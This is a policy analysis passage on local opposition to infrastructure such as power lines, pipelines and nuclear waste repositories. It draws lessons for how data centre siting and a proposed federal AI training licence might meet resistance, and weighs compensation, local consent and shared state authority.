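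Some of them then blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and gunfire injured a guard. County sheriffs asked for help, and in January 1978 Governor Rudy Perpich made 175 state troopers available. Over the next five years vandals shot out at least 9,500 insulators and brought down 14 or 16 towers, depending on the account.

The line began commercial operation in August 1979 and still carries electricity, but the protests changed the law for later projects. Minnesota gave landowners stronger rights and higher payments, and Congress made it easier to put power lines beside highways. Utilities also learned to consult people earlier, according to Inside Climate News, and by 2017 they had finished about 800 miles of new lines in the region with much less trouble.

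### Trans Mountain

The Trans Mountain pipeline carries oil from Edmonton, in Alberta, to the coast of British Columbia near Vancouver. Its owner, Kinder Morgan, applied in 2013 to expand it. Canada's federal government, which has authority over pipelines between provinces, approved the expansion in November 2016 with 157 conditions. The next year, a new government took office in British Columbia and promised to use every available tool to stop the project.

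One of those tools was a proposed provincial permit for companies that handle heavy oil. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected it in January 2020 as beyond the province's powers, according to York University's *SCC Dismisses BC Government’s Appeal and Secures Legal Win for Trans Mountain* (2020). Kinder Morgan had already left by then, having stopped all non-essential spending on the expansion in April 2018 after spending C$1.1 billion. Kinder Morgan Canada (2018) said it had won every legal challenge so far, but its chief executive, Steve Kean, said "a company cannot litigate its way to an in-service pipeline" while governments disagreed. The company gave the governments until 31 May to find a solution, and the federal government bought the pipeline and the expansion project for C$4.5 billion.

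British Columbia drove out the investor without a valid law. The threat of further action, with a construction season approaching, made the remaining investment too risky for shareholders.

The Federal Court of Appeal then quashed the federal approval in August 2018, in a case brought by the Tsleil-Waututh Nation and others. Olszynski (2018), in *Federal Court of Appeal Quashes Trans Mountain Pipeline Approval*, explains that the regulator had wrongly left the extra tanker traffic out of its review. The court also found that the government had not consulted First Nations properly. Indigenous opinion was divided, and 43 communities supported Kinder Morgan. After addressing both problems, the government approved the project again in 2019.

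The expansion opened on 1 May 2024 and cost C$34.2 billion, compared with a 2017 estimate of C$7.4 billion. Political opposition accounts for only part of the increase. Builders also had serious engineering problems. For example, they couldn't blast one stretch of rock, so they had to use narrower pipe there and add pumping stations.

The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Trans Mountain Pipeline* (2024) valued the whole system at C$29.6 billion to C$33.4 billion. That is C$0.8 billion to C$4.6 billion less than the cost of the expansion alone, without the purchase price. But by May 2026 the pipeline was carrying 850,000 barrels a day, close to its capacity, and its chief executive insisted that taxpayers would get their money back. The government might keep it indefinitely, according to The Canadian Press' *Trans Mountain and its federal parent see case for Ottawa owning pipeline* (2026).

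Canada is now planning another oil pipeline along roughly the same route, at an estimated cost of C$35.2 billion to C$43.7 billion. In July 2026, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that the province had no authority to stop it and would not go to court this time (Common Dreams, *Canadians Rip Carney for 'Pouring Fuel on the Flames of the Climate*). The earlier defeat probably influenced him, as did a deal with the federal government that promised the province a share of the revenue. Private investors may be harder to win back. Anderson (2026), in *Carney’s expensive Alberta truce*, argues that the public will end up paying again, although the governments had agreed that private capital should cover the cost.

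### Costs, delays and outcomes

| Case | Main opponents | Cost | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PennEast | New Jersey | About $1 billion planned | 6 years from application to cancellation | Never built |
| Backstop authority | States | No project to cost | 20 years to November 2025 | No lines built with it |
| Minnesota power line | Farmers and counties | $1.2 billion in federal loans, probably including the power plant | 5 years from county hearings to operation | Built and still in use |
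| Trans Mountain expansion | British Columbia and some First Nations | C$34.2 billion, up from C$5.4 billion in 2013, plus the C$4.5 billion purchase | About 11 years from application to opening | Built under federal ownership |

The times include ordinary planning and construction, so they overstate the delay that opponents caused.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people write books and bring Supreme Court cases about the projects that go badly. Blaug and Nichols report that FERC approved 474 pipeline projects between 1999 and 2019 and rejected two. By the pipeline industry's count, developers cancelled only five certified pipelines from 2012 to 2023. The industry also studied 81 pipelines that needed 15,694 easements, which are rights to use a strip of someone's land. Companies had to get a court ruling for fewer than 2% of those easements, or about 300.

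However, those figures make building a pipeline look easier than it is. Companies often drop weak projects before they apply. Landowners have good reason to settle when they know the company can take the land anyway. The study of easements covered only pipelines that went into service, so it could not have included PennEast. Still, PennEast was clearly unusual, and someone who knew only the famous cases would greatly overestimate how often states defeat a certified pipeline.

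### Railways and power lines as guides to data centre opposition

Several recent writers have used this history to interpret the opposition to data centres. Zweifel-Keegan's *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* draws on *Powerline*, Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone's 1981 book about the Minnesota protests. It describes a "sacrificial lamb problem", in which a system that serves a whole country burdens local people who get no special benefit from it. Residents who feel ignored by officials may move from hearings to lawsuits and then, as in Minnesota, to sabotage. Zweifel-Keegan notes that data centre opponents do not seem to have resorted to sabotage.

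The idea fits data centres fairly well, since the neighbours get the noise while customers everywhere use the computing. But a county can collect a lot of tax from a data centre, whereas a farmer under the Minnesota line got little beyond a payment for the easement. A data centre developer can also usually buy land from a willing seller and go elsewhere if a town refuses, while the Minnesota utilities had to cross somebody's farm. A local refusal is therefore more likely to move a data centre than to stop it, and few people lose their land to these projects.

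The comparison becomes much closer when a data centre needs a new power line or pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused to let a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter cross state land. If a company had a FERC certificate for such a pipeline, it could take the land under the PennEast ruling. But FERC certifies pipelines that carry gas between states, so a developer that needs a pipeline within one state has to rely on state law.

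*Powerline*, whose authors had coached the protesters, also needs some correction. The farmers were mainly defending their land and used a great deal of energy themselves, though the book presents the dispute as a fight against centralised energy. History News Network points out that the utilities belonged to their rural customers, many of whom wanted the line. Writers who treat every data centre protest as a protest against AI could easily make a similar mistake.

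The railway comparison is less useful. Zweifel-Keegan takes it from the historian Richard White, who argues that American companies built transcontinental railways far ahead of demand and that many later failed. That may be a good warning for investors in data centres, but it doesn't help predict what residents will do. The people who resisted the railways most were Native Americans facing conquest and removal, and Zweifel-Keegan accepts that data centres bring nothing close to that harm.

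In *The Pressure to Build Data Centers—and the Growing Pushback*, Lowther compares data centres with three kinds of project from a long career in energy law, and finds that the results were "far from uniform". Landowners, heating oil companies and rival pipelines opposed the Iroquois gas pipeline for six years, but it opened in 1991 and has since expanded. The company Poseidon built seawater desalination plants in Florida and California, but lost a later California project when regulators refused a permit that the governor supported.

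Lowther also describes North Star, a plan from the early 1970s to ship Soviet gas to Philadelphia. It failed after Congress restricted financing for trade with countries that violated human rights. Congress objected to the Soviet government rather than to ships or terminals. This is probably the best precedent for someone who opposes data centres because of what AI might do. It suggests such a person would achieve more through a national law on AI or its financing than by opposing a single data centre.

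The history of power lines helps explain why neighbours object and how their tactics spread. But it is a poor basis for predicting how much computing the country will lose, because most of the projects involved could not move elsewhere.

### Which tactics would work against a training licence

Opponents in these cases withheld permits, sued, delayed projects until investors gave up, and protested. All four can work against a site, but they would have much less effect on a training run.

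Withholding permits was enough to stop the PennEast pipeline, and a state could also block a data centre that needs an air or water permit. But a developer with a federal training licence and rented chips would need no new state permit. Congress could give states a veto by making a state certificate a condition of the licence, as it did with water quality certificates for pipelines. It could limit this veto by setting states a deadline and letting a federal official override a refusal, as the Coastal Zone Management Act does.

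**Lawsuits.** A state or campaign group could sue over a training licence as well as a site permit, but it would have very little time to stop a training run. Under the gas pipeline rules, opponents have 30 days to ask FERC to reconsider, FERC has 30 days to answer, and opponents then have 60 days to go to court. If everyone used the full time, the case would begin after 120 days, when the 35-day example run would already be over. Opponents would have to move faster and persuade a court to suspend the licence at once. They might do better to challenge the agency's general rules before anyone applied for a licence. Construction takes much longer than a training run, so a court is more likely to rule on a site permit in time to affect the project.

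**Delay.** Kinder Morgan had spent five years and C$1.1 billion on its pipeline expansion when it gave up. The owner of a half-planned data centre is in a similar position, because the money is tied to one place. A state has few ways to delay a training run that can use chips elsewhere. The licensing agency could delay it easily, so opponents might focus on getting the agency to ask for more evidence.

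The Minnesota protesters could disrupt construction because nobody could guard 170 miles of line. A data centre is much easier to protect, although its power lines are not. If an attack cut the power during a training run, the developer could normally resume from its last checkpoint. Peaceful protest could still affect a licence by changing how members of Congress vote, but people living near the data centre would have no more influence over those votes than anyone else.

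A federal power to override local refusals of data centres would therefore need to cover water, electricity and state land as well as zoning, because an unwilling state could use any of these that Congress left out to block a project. Even complete legal authority might not reassure private investors, and the government would then have to pay for the data centre itself, as Canada did with its pipeline.

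## Compensation, consent and shared authority

A government that wants less resistance to a central permit can pay the people a project burdens, ask for their consent, change the project, or share the decision with regional governments. Researchers have tested payment in experiments. The evidence for the other methods comes from a few national cases, where it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the country.

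### Paying the neighbours

In 1993 Switzerland was considering a nuclear waste repository at Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,100 people. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). When first asked, 50.8% said they would accept the repository. The interviewers then asked the same people to suppose that parliament would also pay every resident a yearly sum, which was $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 depending on the respondent. Support fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person accepted.

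The economists argue that many residents had agreed out of civic duty, and that the offer of money weakened this motive by making the decision seem like a sale, an effect called crowding out. The higher offer persuaded only one resident, so the others probably weren't holding out for a better price. The order of the questions is a bigger weakness in the economists' explanation. Everyone had just answered the question without payment, so the sudden mention of money may have offended people who had agreed to take the waste for nothing.

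The survey also predicted the village's behaviour badly. Wolfenschiessen voted for the repository in 1994, with a real payment on offer. The voters of the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002, and a new Swiss law then abolished the cantons' veto over such sites.

Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, avoided the problem of question order by asking each person only once. Simora divided about 6,600 German respondents at random and asked how they would vote on new overhead power lines near their homes. With no payment, 66.8% were in favour. Offering each household €100 or €250 a year cut support by about five percentage points, roughly a fifth of the Swiss effect. At €500 the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Payments to the community made no significant difference at any level, perhaps because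 German law requires communities to spend such money on nature and landscape.

Crowding out may not be the only reason for these results, because an offer of money also suggests that the project will do some harm. Nevadans feared serious harm from the plan to put the country's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, the site Congress had chosen. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 residents, which found that an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition. People's views depended more on the risk to future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy.

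Payment may work better when residents can also refuse. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024) tested a local referendum combined with payments in a randomised choice experiment, and concluded that the combination could overcome opposition to a waste site. Like the Swiss and German results, this finding is based on hypothetical choices, and people may vote differently when the site is real.

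### What data centre developers offer

An AI company could easily afford payments on the Swiss scale. Paying every resident of Wolfenschiessen $6,525 a year would have cost about $13.7 million annually, less than three days' rent for the chips in the example run.

Developers mostly offer to cover the costs they cause instead of handing out cash. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, to replenish more water than they use, and not to ask towns for cuts in property tax. A month later Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. These offers probably look less like a bribe than cash would, because they prevent a loss residents would otherwise suffer. No known experiment has tested this.

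Whether anyone can enforce the offer matters a great deal. A company can drop a voluntary pledge when its plans change. In a community benefits agreement, a developer might promise school funding, noise limits or local jobs. The agreement is a contract, so the town or a residents' group can sue if the developer breaks it. An electricity tariff is stronger still because it applies to every large customer.

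In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio introduced a tariff requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The tariff evidently discouraged speculative projects and reduced the risk that other customers would pay for unused power lines, but the figures don't show whether it made anyone more willing to live near a data centre.

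Large local tax revenues did not prevent a backlash against data centres in Virginia, which is discouraging for developers. Loudoun County gets far more from data centre taxes than a benefit fund would normally provide, and it still stopped Amazon's four buildings. Support for data centres among Virginia voters fell by half in three years while the money was coming in, though it might have fallen further without the money.

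Dropping nondisclosure agreements, as Amazon and Google have begun to do, is a small concession for a company. It also gives opponents more time to organise, so its first measurable effect could well be more opposition, even if the eventual decision is easier to defend.

### Choosing sites with local consent

Finland, Sweden and Canada all gave communities the power to refuse a nuclear waste repository. In Finland, engineers investigated four sites in detail and found all of them suitable, so the company could choose partly on local acceptance. It picked Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. Eurajoki's council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7, according to a comparison by the Municipality of South Bruce, an Ontario community that was a candidate for Canada's repository.

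Sweden began seeking local consent for a nuclear waste site after protests stopped its first search in 1985. In 1992 the waste company SKB invited municipalities to volunteer. Two did, but both withdrew after residents voted no. *Consent Based Siting and Success Stories* (2025), from the American anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, describes how SKB then approached three communities that already had nuclear facilities. Two councils agreed to further studies, and in 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar.

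Östhammar could veto the repository until the government's final decision. Its council voted in favour in October 2020 by 38 to 7, with three abstentions, according to NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020). Swedish law lets the government override such a veto if the project is vital to the country and no better site exists, but the government never had to do so.

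While SKB was still comparing the last two municipalities, the Swedes also agreed that the loser would get 75% of a community development fund and the winner 25%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The winner would also get the jobs. A council therefore had little reason to accept the waste just for the fund, so the payment may have looked less like a bribe.

| | Finland | Sweden | Canada |
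|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | Municipal council | Municipal councils | Volunteer communities, until they signed a final agreement |
| Search began | 1980s | 1970s, then again in 1992 | 2010 |
| Site chosen | 1999 | 2009 | 2024 |
| Status | Operating licence granted in October 2026 | Construction began in January 2025 | Federal assessment under way in June 2026 |

Finland took more than four decades to get from its first site studies to an operating licence for its nuclear waste repository, and the radiation safety authority must still inspect the repository before it can open, according to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026). Consent accounts for only part of that time. After the site was settled, building an underground research facility took eight years, according to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*. Sweden's regulator spent more than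 six years on an application that SKB filed in 2011.

Finland and Sweden are also successful cases among many attempts to site a nuclear waste repository. The US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Designing a Process for Selecting a Site for a Deep-Mined, Geologic Repository* (2015) covered two dozen such efforts in ten countries over half a century. Finland is the first country to grant an operating licence for a spent-fuel repository. The host communities in both countries already had nuclear power plants, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Back-End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* says this made it easier to win them over with economic benefits. In Östhammar, the Swedish host, 82% of respondents to a 2020 poll supported the repository. A farming town that has never had a data centre may be much harder to persuade.

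### Canada's dispute over who must consent

The Canadian case shows that a dispute can continue after a community consents. The council of Ignace, Ontario, voted unanimously in July 2024 to host the repository, and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation also agreed to proceed, though it is running its own approval process. But Grand Council Treaty #3, a regional council of First Nations chiefs, had passed a unanimous resolution against the project. Research Money's *Selecting Canada's nuclear waste disposal site* reports that another nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because the waste organisation had not recognised it as a host.

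In June 2026 federal ministers proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest, which would combine the main federal permits and shift the government's attention from whether to build it to how. We the Nuclear Free North, which opposes the repository, says in *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository a Betrayal of Public Trust* (2026) that listing it would make approval a foregone conclusion. In October the city of Dryden, about 55 kilometres from the site, voted to ask the government not to list the repository, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Canada* (2026).

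Finland's parliament also approved the project years before engineers had studied the rock at full depth, but the municipality had agreed first, knowing that its refusal would have stopped the project. Canada's ministers may lose some of the goodwill earned by a 14-year search if people come to think that the decision was never really open.

Pennsylvania already requires a local government's consent before the state will issue permits for a data centre. The Nordic cases suggest asking for that consent early, when a developer can still go elsewhere cheaply, and inviting several towns to apply. A data centre is much less dangerous than a nuclear waste site and doesn't need decades of geological study, so this might add months to a project. But someone still has to decide which places must consent. A town can agree to a data centre whose power demand raises bills for customers across several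 states who would have no vote.

### Germany's buried power lines

German planners wanted long-distance lines to carry wind power from the north to factories in the south. Many Bavarians objected to the tall pylons. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, reported that the state's premier, Horst Seehofer, said in July 2014 that Bavaria "does not want power lines". The next year the federal government agreed to bury most of the long-distance direct-current lines.

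Grid operators had to replan the routes. Clean Energy Wire's *Power autobahn to be significantly more expensive* (2016) reported an estimate that the cost would triple from the original €4 billion. The largest project, SuedLink, was supposed to open in 2022. It received its last planning approval in October 2025, according to *Milestone* (2025), a notice from the federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The project's operators expect to finish it in 2028.

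Burying power lines won over the Bavarian government, but *Should the power lines go underground or above ground?* (E & M powernews, 2026) concludes that it never brought the wider public acceptance the government hoped for. Residents might have fought overhead lines on the same routes even harder, though nobody can observe that.

By August 2026 the federal government wanted to return to overhead lines for new projects. The head of the network agency estimated that this would save about €16.5 billion on three planned lines, according to Aussiedlerbote's *The requirement to bury cables is nearing completion*. Cable manufacturers, who have invested billions expecting more lines to be buried, cite a study predicting that the change would delay new lines by four to seven years, at a cost of €200 million to €400 million a year. The total cost of the delay would be at most €2.8 billion, much less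 than the estimated savings, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same lines.

Data centre developers can redesign more cheaply. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, even though the developer had promised to replace the water it used. The developer then switched to a design that cools mostly with air and pursued the project outside the city. The new design addressed much of the complaint about water but made the complaint about power harder to answer, because air cooling generally uses more electricity.

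A developer could also split a training run between smaller buildings. Three sites of about 47 megawatts each could carry out the example run, and each would fall below New York's 50-megawatt limit. Smaller sites can calm the neighbours, but the developer would have to deal with three host communities, and a licensing authority would find the run harder to detect and inspect.

### Agreement states

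Governments can also divide the authority itself. The 1959 amendment that helped defeat Minnesota in its case over reactor discharges was intended to let a governor sign an agreement under which the state takes over the licensing and inspection of many radioactive materials, such as those in hospitals and industrial gauges. These agreements have been popular with states. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first has to find that the state's programme protects public health adequately and is compatible with its own. The Commission reviews the programme regularly and can take the authority back.

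Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962, and about 40 states now have one. Together they oversee more than four-fifths of the country's licences for radioactive materials. Some state rules must be essentially identical to the federal ones, while others may be stricter. The commission retains authority over reactors, exports and the disposal of high-level waste.

The number of agreements is good evidence that states will accept a federal standard when they get to run part of the system. But it shows little about resistance, because hospital isotopes never provoked a fight like the one over Shoreham, and states gained no say over reactors. Running a programme also costs money and needs specialists, and Idaho gave its programme back in 1991.

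Congress could offer similar agreements for AI. A federal agency would decide whether the example run could start, and a state that hired enough experts could inspect the data centre's security, receive incident reports and check that the developer kept to the approved amount of compute. This arrangement would suit California better than a state with one rented data centre and no specialists, but it would not satisfy a state that wanted the power to refuse the run.

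### California's emission standards

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California, which had already adopted some. California must apply to the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver for each new set of standards. The agency must grant the waiver unless California was unreasonable in finding that its standards are, overall, at least as protective as the federal ones, the state does not need them for "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or they are unworkable, for example because they give manufacturers too little time. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly.

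Under the Clean Air Act, carmakers face at most two sets of rules instead of fifty, which offers a practical answer to the complaint about a patchwork of AI laws. The Act also requires California's standards to be compared with the federal ones as a whole. This avoids a problem in the floor version of the FRONTIER Act, where courts might have to compare reporting deadlines and audits one by one.

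Suppose Congress required audits above 10^26 FLOP and gave California a similar right to set stricter rules. If California set its threshold at 10^25, the smaller version of the example model, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would need an audit there and in any state that copied the rule. California can set standards for cars sold in the state, wherever they are made, and it could probably treat models the same way. It would have much less control over a training run in Texas if the model never reached Californian customers.

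The waiver has reduced the number of different standards but has not ended the conflict over them. The agency refused a waiver for California's greenhouse gas rules in 2008 and granted it in 2009. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Congress used a fast procedure meant for ordinary federal regulations, although its own auditors and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that waivers did not qualify. California and ten other states sued the same day. A state with similar authority over AI could also lose it after an election.

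### Objections to a training licence

Most of these methods help least with the licence itself. Nobody lives next to a training run in the way they live next to a pylon, so there is no obvious community to pay or to ask for consent. Companies mainly fear delay and leaks, states fear losing their authority, and people of all political views fear that officials or large developers will abuse the system. Better procedure could answer some of these fears, but the evidence for doing so is uneven:

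| Measure | Objection it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials can secretly favour one company | Inference |
| Deadlines | Waiting is expensive | Evidence that they speed up decisions, but not that they reduce opposition |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Refusals may be arbitrary | Court rulings on encryption and due process; inference about opposition |
| Expiry dates | Temporary controls become permanent | The record on state preemption is discouraging |
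| A role for states | Washington takes all the authority | Some evidence from agreement states and vehicle emissions |

Published criteria would have answered the main complaint about the administration's secret review framework. An agency could keep its hacking tests confidential and still publish which runs need a licence, what security it requires and who decides. Criteria for security would be easier to publish than criteria for a model's future abilities.

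The best evidence on deadlines comes from drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees in return for meeting review targets, and the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Staff hired with the fees probably explain much of the drop. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data.

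Congress would also have to decide what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If the application were then approved automatically, an overworked agency could let a dangerous run start by accident. If it were refused, the deadline would do little for the developer unless a court could order a quick decision. Developers could avoid much of the cost of waiting by applying before their chips arrive.

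Written reasons would let a developer fix a problem or challenge a refusal, and would help outsiders notice favouritism. The Nevada survey suggests trust in the responsible agency matters a great deal, but it didn't test whether reasons or appeals create that trust. An appeal would also have to be fast enough to be useful for a five-week run.

Expiry dates did not persuade the states to accept two attempts at preemption, the 2025 moratorium and the June 2026 draft. Those dates limited how long the states would lose power, but the states would have received little in return. An expiry date on the licensing power might reassure people who fear a permanent federal authority over computing, since Congress would have to vote to keep it. But the expiry date would also give companies a reason to wait for the law to lapse.

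A role for states has more support in past practice, but the idea that it would work for training runs is still a guess. Congress could let states comment on applications, enforce conditions and receive a share of the licence fees. The Swiss and German experiments are a reason for caution about sharing fees, because people who already suspect that a company is buying its permission might see the money as confirmation.

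None of these measures would satisfy someone who thinks that nobody should train such a model. The hearings on the Minnesota power line's route did little to calm farmers who did not want the line at all. A licensing agency that could only attach conditions to a training run would have the same trouble with people who want the run stopped. They would have little reason to take part unless the agency could refuse a license and there was a credible chance that it would.
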